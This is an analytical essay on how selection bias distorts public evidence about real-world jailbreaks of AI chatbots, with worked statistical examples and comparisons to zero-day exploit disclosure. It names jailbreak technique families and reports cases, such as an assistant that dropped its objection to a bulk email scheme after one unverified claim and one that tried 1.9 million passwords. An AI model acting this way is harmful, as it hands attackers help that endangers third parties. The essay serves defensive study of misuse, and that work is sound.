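# Selection bias and limited visibility in evidence about real-world jailbreak methods

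## What counts as a jailbreak, and where public evidence about attacks comes from

Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding assistants train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with a bomb, and many add filters that screen users' inputs and the models' answers. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. People have posted such inputs on Reddit and Discord since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By December 2023, Shen, Chen and colleagues had gathered 1,405 of them for *Do Anything Now* (2023). The public has since learned about jailbreaks from forum posts, criminal adverts, company reports, research collections and, occasionally, logs that attackers left exposed. Each source contains only the attacks that somebody chose to share, managed to detect or decided to publish.

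A security team defending an AI product, or an official writing rules for one, needs to know how real misusers get forbidden help. Staff at AI companies can check their own logs, but everyone else has to infer the answer, and tests by outsiders provide only part of it. In *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. Determined outsiders can evidently bypass safeguards, but this test doesn't show how often people do so with bad intent or which methods they use.

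### Hosted models and attack routes

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), so the provider can see and block what they do. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and alter. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, this choice affects what attackers can do. Users of a hosted model can usually only send it queries, while someone who controls the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals.

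The choice also determines who holds the evidence. NIST notes that monitoring and logging may let the provider of a hosted model identify both attempted and successful attacks. No provider has a comparable log for a model that runs on a user's own computer.

Official definitions of a jailbreak differ in ways that change what an analyst would count. NIST defines it as an attack, made through prompts by the main user of a system, that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so a failed attempt qualifies. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an adversary who induces the model to drop its safeguards, which is closer to requiring that the attack succeed. The entry also covers changes to the model's weights. A downloadable model without refusals is better called an uncensored model, since its user has no safeguards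 to defeat.

Prompt injection causes similar confusion. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that another person's AI system later reads, and that person is often the victim. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so it excludes injections that only divert the system from one permitted task to another.

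An attack route is broader than a jailbreak and includes any way a misuser gets forbidden help, whether through a copied public prompt, a privately developed jailbreak, a false pretext or a stolen account. These routes overlap. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes an underground market in which sellers offer discounted premium AI accounts alongside jailbreak prompts. An account can let a banned user back in or put another person's name on the activity, but it doesn't weaken the model's refusals. Many of the criminal AI services described in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* were wrappers, meaning that the seller passes customers' requests to a mainstream model and adds a jailbreak prompt. Analysts could reasonably classify such a service as a criminal tool, resold access or a jailbreak.

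### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Plenty of harmful use involves no jailbreak. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) distinguish harms that require specialist adaptation from harms that a model makes possible "out of the box". Their example of the latter is the image generator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which people used in early 2026 to make sexualised images of real people without consent. Its makers had promoted it as having very few restrictions on sexual content. In the underground forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people used AI mostly for generic programming tasks, such as checking errors and looking up commands. A model will do these tasks for anybody, and users need never mention a criminal purpose.

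False pretexts are a borderline case. Suppose a user falsely says that the server under attack is their own, and the model helps. The claim counts as a jailbreak only if the model would have refused without it. Testing this requires sending the same request with and without the claim, which researchers can do but readers of old logs usually cannot. Shen and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on six models. One of them, an open model called Dolly, answered about 86% of forbidden questions with no jailbreak prompt attached, so a high jailbreak success rate on Dolly would be little evidence that the jailbreaks worked.

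Some logs do show that a jailbreak occurred, because they record the model's refusal before it complied. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had left behind, includes a case in which an assistant objected to a bulk email scheme, then withdrew the objection after one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. This is a jailbreak under any of the definitions above, although it took no technical skill.

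### Attempts, successes and harm

A jailbreak attempt is a request meant to get past a safeguard. It succeeds when the model gives the forbidden help, and harm follows only if a person uses that help against someone. Public sources often fail to distinguish these stages, though cases that Cisco Talos collected show how much their outcomes can differ. One operator got the basic parts of a tool for flooding websites with traffic before the model began refusing, so the refusals came too late to matter much. Another had an assistant try around 1.9 million passwords, and although the assistant complied fully, none of the logins succeeded.

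A successful attack is harder to define for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. In experiments by Mia and colleagues, a defence could filter out an agent's unsafe final answer even though its planning, memory or use of tools had already gone wrong. A researcher who scores only the final answer would record a failed attack. Mia and colleagues therefore measure three properties separately: whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, whether it resists jailbreaks, and what an agent built on it does.

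Sources also start at different points in this sequence. Forum users mostly share attempts, with or without proof that they worked, while incident databases start with harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews one classification scheme in which an AI harm requires a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. That scheme would exclude a jailbreak whose output nobody used, as well as a real crime in which the investigators never learned that the culprit had used AI.

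### Families of technique

The following families cover most of what the public sources describe:

- Role-play: the user asks the model to answer as a character, or from within a story, where its normal rules supposedly do not apply.
- False pretext: the user claims a permission, an ownership or a professional purpose that nobody verifies.
- Encoding: the user disguises the wording of a request so that the model still understands it but the safeguards may not catch it.
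- Splitting a request: the user breaks a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless one at a time.
- Automated search: software, often a second AI model, writes and tests many inputs until one succeeds.

Researchers have no agreed list of jailbreak methods. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven families, including persuasion, privilege escalation and data poisoning, and its taxonomy draws partly on attacks from a contest in which people tried to break models. NIST instead divides attacks largely by how the attacker finds them, whether by hand, by mathematical optimisation or with the help of another model. Mia and colleagues catalogue 116 published attacks and sort most of them by the part of an AI system they target. If one source labels a third of attacks "persuasion" and another labels a tenth that way, the difference may come from how the sources classify attacks. Shen and colleagues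 also found that attackers combine techniques within a single prompt, so a classifier that allows only one label per prompt loses some of that information.

### Where the evidence comes from

An observation channel is a way for people outside the company that runs the model to learn about attacks. Most public evidence comes through the five channels below.

| Channel | Who produces the record | What it counts | Who is missing |
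|---|---|---|---|
| Open forums | Users who post and rate prompts; researchers who collect the posts | Prompts, posts, user accounts | People who keep working methods to themselves; most failed attempts |
| Criminal markets | Sellers and buyers; researchers and security firms who watch them | Adverts, threads, chat messages | State actors and closed groups; people with no need to buy or boast |
| Company threat reports | Providers of hosted models | Accounts, case studies, campaigns | Attackers the provider did not notice or chose not to describe; users of other firms' models |
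| Research datasets | Academics, companies, contest organisers | Prompts or conversations, with or without labels | Misusers who avoid the sampled sites or services; in contests, nearly all real misusers |
| Independent evidence | Security analysts who recover logs, courts, journalists, incident databases | Sessions, cases, incidents | Careful attackers who leave no traces; victims who never learn that AI played a part |

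Some of the gaps are deliberate. Hughes and colleagues draw on more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years, but they state that they study the cybercrime underground and exclude serious organised crime and nation states. Other gaps come from how the evidence became public. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the logs that Cisco Talos analysed are public because hackers accidentally exposed them online, and people who make that mistake may differ from people who do not. Axios also reported that the hackers used mostly closed models, but this finding probably partly reflects where the analysts looked, because the logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which mainly connect to closed models.

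Material also passes between channels. Shen and colleagues built a research dataset largely from forum posts and prompt-sharing sites, and added two collections that others had made. Krawczyk and colleagues list one prompt dataset that is a repackaged version of another, with added labelling errors. Two channels may therefore agree about which attacks are common only because one copied from the other.

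### Why the counts do not add up

The units in the third column of the table are hard to compare because nobody outside the providers has the figures to convert prompts, accounts, conversations or campaigns into one another. A campaign can run through many accounts, an account can hold hundreds of conversations, and thousands of strangers can paste the same prompt. The choice of unit matters even within a single study. The 1,405 jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection came from 803 user accounts. The gap is wider in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026. Counting reports as incidents would overstate the total about fourfold and give the most weight to whatever the press had covered most.

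The ranking of attack routes depends on what is counted. In an invented example, a thousand hobbyists each paste the same public prompt into one conversation, while a single fraud group runs a private jailbreak through 50 accounts and 10,000 conversations. The public and private routes tie at one each by distinct prompts, but the public prompt makes up 95% of the activity by accounts and about 9% by conversations. A company that reports only organised campaigns would list only the fraud group. All of these figures are correct, and the example assumes that every attack is visible. When some attacks are hidden, selection bias, the error that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases that exist, can distort the ranking further.

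Large datasets don't solve the problem either. One of the largest prompt collections in Krawczyk and colleagues' review has 602,000 entries, but it focuses narrowly on one kind of attack and doesn't label which entries are attacks. Researchers therefore can't use it to calculate any proportion that a policymaker would care about.

### What depends on the answer

Developers train and test their defences on attacks they know about. For anyone without a provider's logs, those are largely published attacks. Researchers publish an attack when it is new or scores well, which may have little to do with how often criminals use it. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding in its logs, and most of the time a plain claim of permission was enough. A team that focused on elaborate disguises could therefore report excellent test results and still be vulnerable to the most common method in those logs.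 Relying only on logs could also mislead developers, because skilled attackers may be the ones who leave none. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can do.

The same problem affects judgements of overall risk. Hughes and colleagues, writing in March 2026, found little disruption of the criminal economy and some encouraging signs that safeguards were working. Five months later, Cisco Talos concluded that safeguards had given little protection. Differences in their evidence help explain the contrast. The forum discussions used by Hughes and colleagues include many people who tried AI, got little from it and complained, whereas the logs used by Talos come from people who were already using an AI tool on a project. The models had also advanced between the two reports. Neither source shows what share of all misusers succeed, and citing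 only one would give a policymaker a very one-sided view of the risk.

The choice of remedy also depends on the route misusers take. If they mostly copy public prompts, providers can prevent a good deal of misuse by testing each new model against those prompts. Some providers evidently do not. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged. Checks on users' identity and credentials would be more effective against false pretexts and resold accounts. None of these measures prevents the misuse of uncensored models, and at least one attacker in the Cisco Talos logs switched to one when a hosted model refused.

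## How selective observation changes the apparent mix of attacks

A statistical formula relates the true mix of attacks, meaning the share of all successful attacks that takes each route, to the mix in the public record. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher and gives it in general form. If each kind of event has its own chance of being recorded, its share of the record is its true share multiplied by that chance, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%.

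An attack on a hosted model usually enters company reports in two steps. The detection rate is the share of attacks of a given kind that the provider notices. The publication rate is the share of those noticed attacks that somebody then describes in public. The formula becomes:

*recorded share of a route = (its true share × its detection rate × its publication rate) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all routes)*

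For a forum, the chance that somebody posts the attack replaces the two rates.

Selective observation changes the apparent mix only when some routes are more likely to be recorded than others. If a provider doubled its detection rate for every route, the recorded mix would stay the same. A route with no chance of being recorded is missing from the data, and no later correction can recover it. Rao gives the example of a study of albinism that finds families through their albino children. In such a study, couples who both carry the gene but have no albino child cannot be distinguished from other couples. Users of uncensored models are likewise missing from company reports.

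Real cases often face more than two hurdles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages between an AI harm and a public database, including recognising that AI played a part and passing the record to someone who reports it. The paper notes that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". A case with an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages has a 26% chance of reaching the database. If the chance at each stage is 50%, the overall chance is below 2%.

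### A worked example

In this invented example, misusers carry out 1,000 successful attacks: 300 with copied public prompts, 500 with a false pretext and 200 with a private jailbreak. The provider notices 60% of the public-prompt attacks, 20% of the pretext attacks and 5% of the private jailbreaks. It then describes 10% of the attacks it noticed in each of the first two groups and 50% of the private jailbreaks it noticed, perhaps because it finds new methods more interesting. Forum users post 30% of the public-prompt attacks, 1% of the pretext attacks and 2% of the private jailbreaks.

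| Route | All attacks | Noticed by the provider | Published by the provider | Posted on forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied public prompt | 300 (30%) | 180 (62%) | 18 (55%) | 90 (91%) |
| False pretext | 500 (50%) | 100 (34%) | 10 (30%) | 5 (5%) |
| Private jailbreak | 200 (20%) | 10 (3%) | 5 (15%) | 4 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 33 | 99 |

False pretexts are the most common route, but a reader of the company's reports would conclude that public prompts are. The forum data support the same wrong conclusion even more strongly. Someone who compared the two sources might reasonably but wrongly take their agreement on the top route as confirmation.

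The reported share of private jailbreaks is fairly close to the actual share only because two biases partly offset each other. Weak detection cuts their share from 20% of attacks to 3% of detected attacks, and the provider's preference for publishing them raises it to 15% of reports. If the provider published only 10% of them, as it does with everything else, their share of reports would fall to about 3%, even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

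Changes in detection can also create false trends. Suppose the next year brings the same 1,000 attacks, but the provider now notices 40% of false pretexts instead of 20%. It would publish 20 such cases instead of 10, and their share of its reports would rise from 30% to 47%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns that company disclosures have this problem because companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their criteria may change over time. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a stable bias has less effect on a comparison between two periods. However, the bias does not stay stable when a provider is improving its monitoring.

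### Why a larger sample does not help

If every count in the example were 100 times larger, the provider would publish 3,300 cases out of 100,000 attacks. The recorded shares would still be 55%, 30% and 15%, but the margin of error would shrink. With 33 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of private jailbreaks runs from about 3% to 27%, which includes the true figure of 20%. With 3,300 cases, it runs from about 14% to 16%, which excludes the true figure.

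Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for this kind of error:

*recorded average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ*

Here f is the fraction of all cases that the record contains, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across all cases, which for a share is at most 0.5. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a case's value and whether it enters the record. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when the chance of detection depends on the route. The number of recorded cases affects the error only through f, so collecting more cases from a proportionally larger population leaves the error unchanged.

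A small correlation can cause a large error. In the invented example, ρ for false pretexts is only about −0.07, but their recorded share is 20 percentage points too low. A random sample of about six attacks would, on average, estimate that share as accurately as either the 33 published cases or the 3,300.

Meng's real example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, an estimate from 2.3 million responses is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Meng sums up the problem as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same analysis to the 2024 election. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a similar case, comparing two surveys of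 Covid vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points, while the smaller one, with a median of 2,700, was off by 14.

A larger collection is more likely to contain at least one example of a rare route. One genuine example is enough to show that the route exists, but it can't show how common the route is.

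### Working back from the record

An analyst who knew the detection and publication rates could reverse the calculation by dividing each published count by both. If half of detected private jailbreaks are published, five published cases imply ten detections. Ten detections imply 200 attacks at a 5% detection rate, but 1,000 at a 1% rate. If the other two routes still account for 300 and 500 attacks, lowering the detection rate from 5% to 1% moves private jailbreaks from the rarest route, with 20% of attacks, to the most common, with 56%, even though the published evidence is the same.

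Survey statisticians use the same method to correct for groups that are less likely to answer, and Meng warns that it is extremely sensitive to errors in small probabilities. For public prompts, using a detection rate of 59% instead of 60% raises the estimate only from 300 attacks to 305. For private jailbreaks, the same one-point error, 4% instead of 5%, raises it from 200 to 250. The correction is therefore least reliable for the attacks that are hardest for providers to detect.

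Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if both rates were known exactly, a count of five would be compatible with anywhere from about 65 to 470 private jailbreaks. A longer record would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the rates.

No provider publishes detection rates by route, and outsiders can't calculate them from the published cases. As Meng points out, everything in a sample has been recorded, so the sample has no direct information about what affects the chance of being recorded. Meng could estimate ρ for 2016 because the election later showed how people had voted. Jailbreak researchers have no comparable record of all attacks, although seeded tests, random audits and capture-recapture methods can recover some of the missing information.

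Publication rates are a little easier to estimate. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) estimates how the chance of publishing a scientific study depends on its results, using either systematic replications or collections of studies on one question, and then uses this to correct the published estimates. A similar correction for company reports would recover the mix of attacks the company noticed, but in the invented example that mix is further from the truth than the published one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects posts on X about AI systems that appear to deceive their users, has the same limit. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

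### What "we have not observed it" is worth

A provider may truthfully say that it has never observed a certain kind of attack. If n such attacks took place and the provider had an independent chance d of noticing each one, the probability that it noticed none is (1 − d)^n. For 50 attacks, this probability is 36% at a detection rate of 2%, so it would be unsurprising if the provider had noticed none. At a detection rate of 20%, the probability is about 1 in 70,000, so noticing none would be strong evidence that the 50 attacks did not happen.

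Outsiders also have to account for the publication rate. If a provider notices 20% of attacks and publishes 10% of those, each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public. The provider would almost certainly know about at least one of the 50 attacks, but the public would have a 36% chance of hearing about none of them.

Ecologists face the same problem when they search for animals that hide. *Inferring the absence of a species*, a study of three European snakes, notes that a sighting shows a species is present, but researchers can only infer its absence with some degree of probability. To do that, they need to know their chance of finding the animal on each visit. In *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, surveyors with a 33% chance per visit needed seven visits without a sighting to be 95% confident that a site had no snakes. When there were fewer shelters to look under, the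 chance fell to 19% and they needed 15 visits.

*Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses the general rule N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), where N is the number of visits without a sighting needed to conclude that a species is absent, p is the chance of detection per visit and C is the desired confidence. Unlike ecologists, who know how many visits they made, a provider doesn't know how many attacks it faced, but it can use the rule to set an upper limit on that number. At 95% confidence, a provider that has detected no attacks can rule out more than about 150 if its detection rate is 2%, and more than about 13 if it is 20%.

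The calculation assumes that the provider's chances of noticing different attacks are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose one group makes all 50 attacks with the same jailbreak, and the provider's filter either recognises that jailbreak every time or never does. If the chance that the filter recognises it is 20%, the probability of no sightings is 80%, however many attacks the group makes. A private method that works against a filter once may well keep working, so a lack of sightings is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

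Readers' prior beliefs also matter. If a reader thought a route was equally likely to have produced 50 attacks or none, and none were seen at a 2% detection rate, the reader should still think there is a 27% chance that it produced 50.

If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, medical researchers use a rule of thumb that puts the upper 95% limit on its frequency at about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. By the 3/n rule, a review of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that found no private jailbreaks would put their frequency below about 0.3%, provided that the reviewers could recognise one. On a service with 100 million conversations, there could still be 300,000.

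Zero counts are particularly weak evidence about rare things. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA markers that occur in liver cancer but not in healthy tissue. It had 981 candidates that seemed absent from healthy samples, but a calculation of how much evidence the zero counts provided showed that absence was well supported for only eight.

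### Why cases go missing

Survivorship bias arises when cases must survive some process before anyone can record them. The standard example is Abraham Wald's work for the US military during the Second World War. In the popular story, officers want to add armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to protect the engines instead, because planes hit there do not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic details, although a colleague of Wald's later confirmed the central idea.

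Wald's original memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), are more technical. Casselman works through one of their examples, in which 400 planes set out and 380 return, 60 of them with hits. If enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes and every hit was equally dangerous, a plane had about an 85% chance of surviving a hit. The method depends on knowing how many planes took off, and jailbreak researchers have no equivalent total. Company reports also reverse the usual survivorship problem, because they describe the attackers the company caught and omit those who got away.

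Reporting bias occurs later, when someone knows about a case and its content affects whether they make it public. In the invented example, the provider's preference for publishing private jailbreaks is a reporting bias. *Scheming in the wild* identifies several others in posts by users: dramatic behaviour is more likely to prompt a post, less technical users may not recognise what they have seen, and professional developers may have to keep their transcripts confidential.

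Whether this bias can be corrected depends on which factors are related to an attack's chance of being recorded. Suppose a provider monitors English conversations better than others, but within each language it is equally likely to notice every route. If it knew how attacks were divided between languages, it could give more weight to cases from the poorly monitored ones and recover the true mix of routes. This doesn't work if the chance of recording depends on the missing information. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes such data as having a "non-ignorable" mechanism. Private jailbreaks are an obvious candidate, since attackers may design them to avoid detection, and the route then affects whether anyone discovers it.

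Rao gives an example in which researchers could partly correct for selection bias. They wanted to know the average capacity of skulls from ancient graves in Africa, but could measure it only on unbroken ones. In at least two collections, smaller skulls appeared to have survived better, so the average for the intact skulls was too low. The researchers could still measure the length, breadth or height of the broken skulls and use these to estimate the missing capacities. An unnoticed jailbreak may leave a full conversation in the provider's logs, but outsiders usually have no part of it from which to make a similar estimate.

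### Bounds when the rates are unknown

When analysts can't estimate the rates, they can still calculate which answers are compatible with the record. Economists call this partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) starts with no assumptions about the missing cases, so the range of possible answers is as wide as the missing share. In the invented example, someone who knew there had been 1,000 attacks would still know nothing about 967 of them, and private jailbreaks could make up anywhere from 0.5% to 97.2% of the total. Assuming that the missing attacks resemble the published ones narrows this range to a single figure, 15%, but that figure is wrong.

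Weaker assumptions give answers between those extremes. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) estimated the share of people in Illinois who had caught the virus by April 6, 2020, when only about 0.5% had been tested. Without any assumption about untested people, the range would have covered more than 99 percentage points. They assumed that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested people, because doctors mostly tested those with symptoms or known contacts. With a further assumption about the accuracy of negative tests, they put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

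Even a range this wide can rule things out. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but Manski and Molinari's upper bound on the fatality rate among all infected people was 8.6%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) refined the approach and, at an early stage, could exclude fatality rates as low as those of flu, again by assuming only the direction of the selection.

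For jailbreaks, a comparable assumption might be that attacks with public prompts are at least as likely to enter the record as private jailbreaks. The example's 18 published cases with public prompts and 5 with private jailbreaks would then imply at least one private jailbreak for every 3.6 attacks with public prompts. The assumption is plausible because providers can search for text they already know. It could fail if companies are so eager to publish new methods that this outweighs the difficulty of detecting them.

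An upper bound requires a limit on how strong the selection is. Suppose an analyst assumes that public prompts are between one and ten times as likely to enter the company's record as each of the other routes. Ignoring chance variation, the 33 published cases then allow these ranges:

| Route | Recorded share | Possible true share | True share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied public prompt | 55% | 11–55% | 30% |
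| False pretext | 30% | 13–81% | 50% |
| Private jailbreak | 15% | 4–64% | 20% |

The analyst can't rank the routes but can say that public prompts account for at most 55% of attacks. A policymaker considering a measure that works only against public prompts could use that figure.

The total number of attacks is harder to bound from above than from below. Genuine published cases set a minimum, as Mengesha and colleagues note for incident databases. But suppose that 1% to 20% of private jailbreaks are detected, and that 10% to 100% of those detected are published. The five published cases could then represent between 25 and 5,000 attacks. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, as it does here.

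Bounds are also only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If the analyst applied the same one-to-ten assumption to the 99 forum posts in the example, the possible share of public prompts would be 50–91%, but the true share is 30%. Forum users were 30 times as likely to post a public prompt as a false pretext, and the analyst could not have known from the posts alone that ten was too low.

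## Why working methods stay private

In the worked example, forum users rarely posted private jailbreaks. Real attackers have a good reason to withhold theirs too, because posting a working jailbreak on an open forum also reveals it to the company that can block it.

### The attacker's calculation

Suppose a provider has a 1% chance of noticing a jailbreak each time someone uses it, and blocks it as soon as it does. On average, people will get about 100 uses out of the jailbreak before it stops working, no matter who they are. If they all use it equally often, each can expect:

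*uses per person = 1 ÷ (number of people × chance of detection per use)*

Suppose a jailbreak can be used 100 times before the provider blocks it. A fraud group that keeps it private gets all 100 uses, but if the group shares it with 99 others, it can expect only one. Posting the jailbreak on a public forum may be even worse for the group, because the provider's staff can read the post and block the jailbreak before many people have tried it.

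Someone who posts a jailbreak gains mainly reputation. Hobbyists may value that and have no further use for a jailbreak once they have shown that it works. Researchers also gain from publishing, since a later fix doesn't reduce the credit they get for a paper. A criminal or an intelligence service gains nothing from a reputation on Reddit and loses a working tool.

Sellers need customers to know that they have a working method, but they don't need to reveal it. A wrapper service, for example, lets customers use a jailbreak prompt without seeing it. Some sellers have also turned researchers away. Sellers may profit when a method stops working. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study of secret software flaws by the research organisation RAND, reports that one team preferred its attack tools to expire after 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

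The calculation also assumes that the provider will fix the jailbreaks it learns about, which doesn't always happen. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked. If publication doesn't lead to a fix, attackers lose little by sharing. Secrecy should therefore matter most for the hosted models whose providers respond fastest.

### How long software flaws stay secret

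The best-measured parallel is the zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw with no publicly released fix. Attackers who write exploits, code that takes advantage of such flaws, face a similar choice between secrecy and disclosure.

Ablon and Bogart studied a private stock of 207 exploits, using data collected between 2002 and 2016. An anonymous group supplied the data. Its customers included governments, and some of its researchers had worked for governments. More than half of the exploits were still unknown to the public. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from initial discovery until the flaw became public. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found that no characteristic reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, including the type of flaw and the software affected, but they had too few cases to rule one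 out.

They also measured how often outsiders independently found and disclosed the same flaws. This happened to about 5.7% of the stock in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years. Whether the overlap is high or low therefore depends on the period measured.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7%, among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, though over different periods. The two studies also covered different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues measured the time to rediscovery from a flaw's disclosure, whereas the RAND data came from a group that mostly kept its discoveries private. People who report flaws may search in similar places and so find the same ones more often. Even at the higher rate, most flaws had only one known finder.

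The RAND data also have selection problems. The supplier removed another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive, and these may have been among the most valuable. Ablon and Bogart also had no data from a rival private group, so they could compare the remaining exploits only with public knowledge. Some of the flaws they counted as secret may have been known to other people who had not disclosed them.

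Their report lists several reasons for this silence. A researcher may have found a flaw with a colleague who still wants to use it, may be saving it for a contest with a large prize, or may find the software company difficult to deal with. Some circles consider public disclosure bad form. Experienced developers avoid even hinting at what they have found, because others may be able to find a flaw once they know which piece of code contains it. A hint about a jailbreak, such as which family of techniques works, could also save other people a lot of searching.

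### What defenders see of secret flaws

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, also reviews the flaws that defenders have caught attackers using. In the review for 2019, Stone (2020) set out to identify technical trends but found that detection was too poor to support significant conclusions.

Of the 20 flaws detected that year, 11 were in Microsoft products and one was in Android. Stone thought it would be wrong to infer that attackers targeted Windows 11 times as often as Android. Security companies had spent many more years building detection tools for Windows, and the restrictions that protect phones also make it hard for outsiders to install such tools on them. The count also depended heavily on two organizations, Google's Threat Analysis Group and the security company Kaspersky, which had found more than half of the flaws.

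The number of 0-days known to have been used in attacks rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, attributes most of the increase to better detection and disclosure. Apple and Google's Android team had recently started using their security notices to mark flaws that attackers might already be exploiting. Without this change, the count would probably have missed 12 of the 58, because the people who reported them chose to remain anonymous.

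The figure for 2021 then kept rising, to 69 in Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) and 106 in Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024). The 2024 report was the first to combine the work of two Google teams, so broader coverage may explain some of the increase. Still, the original review covered little more than half of the flaws that Google now counts for that year. Google also warned against treating the apparent 40% fall in 2022 as a clear-cut success.

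Detection also affects which methods look common. Stone considered only two of the 58 flaws in the 2021 review novel. This could mean that attackers rarely need anything new, but Stone also asks whether defenders mostly find familiar kinds of flaw because they know how to detect those. Even when defenders found a flaw, they often learned little about the attack. The code attackers had used was publicly available for only five of the 58.

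### Where the parallel breaks

Jailbreaks can take much less time to replace than software exploits. Ablon and Bogart found that developers needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after they had found a suitable flaw. A jailbreak that relies on a false pretext may take only one sentence to write. People who can replace a method in a minute have little reason to guard it or to post it, so ordinary methods can be missing from forums even though nobody is trying to hide them.

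Some jailbreaks take a lot of work. Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen for dangerous content, by challenging outsiders to find a universal jailbreak. In this test, that meant getting answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying. A criminal who put that much work into a jailbreak would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

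Providers of hosted models can also see more of the attacks on their products than software companies can. An exploit usually runs on the victim's computer, where the software's maker may never see it, but every jailbreak of a hosted model passes through the provider's servers. Anthropic says it uses one set of classifiers to block harmful uses in real time and more powerful ones to search for jailbreaks afterwards. A provider can therefore be familiar with a method that the public doesn't know about.

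Having the data doesn't guarantee that a company will find the attack. Stone expected software makers to be best at detecting attacks on their own products, because they have the most information about those products. In 2019 they received credit for only one of the 20 known flaws, and they shared that credit with an outside researcher. In 2021 they found 17 of 58. They may have become better at detection, more willing to disclose what they found, or both.

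A private jailbreak is also unlikely to last as long as the average exploit in the RAND study. A provider can change the safeguards on a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas a software fix may take years to reach every device. The models also change quickly. OpenAI opened applications for its bounty on GPT-5.5 jailbreaks in April 2026, and by the end of July it accepted only jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6. A method may still work on a new model, but attackers can't count on it.

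Overlap is also harder to measure for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Two people who find the same software flaw can usually point to the same piece of code. If two users falsely claim to be security testers in different words, it isn't obvious whether they have found one jailbreak or two. An analyst would find almost no overlap by comparing exact wording, but a great deal by comparing families of technique. The RAND figure of 5.7% a year therefore can't be applied to jailbreaks.

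### Defenders keep methods secret too

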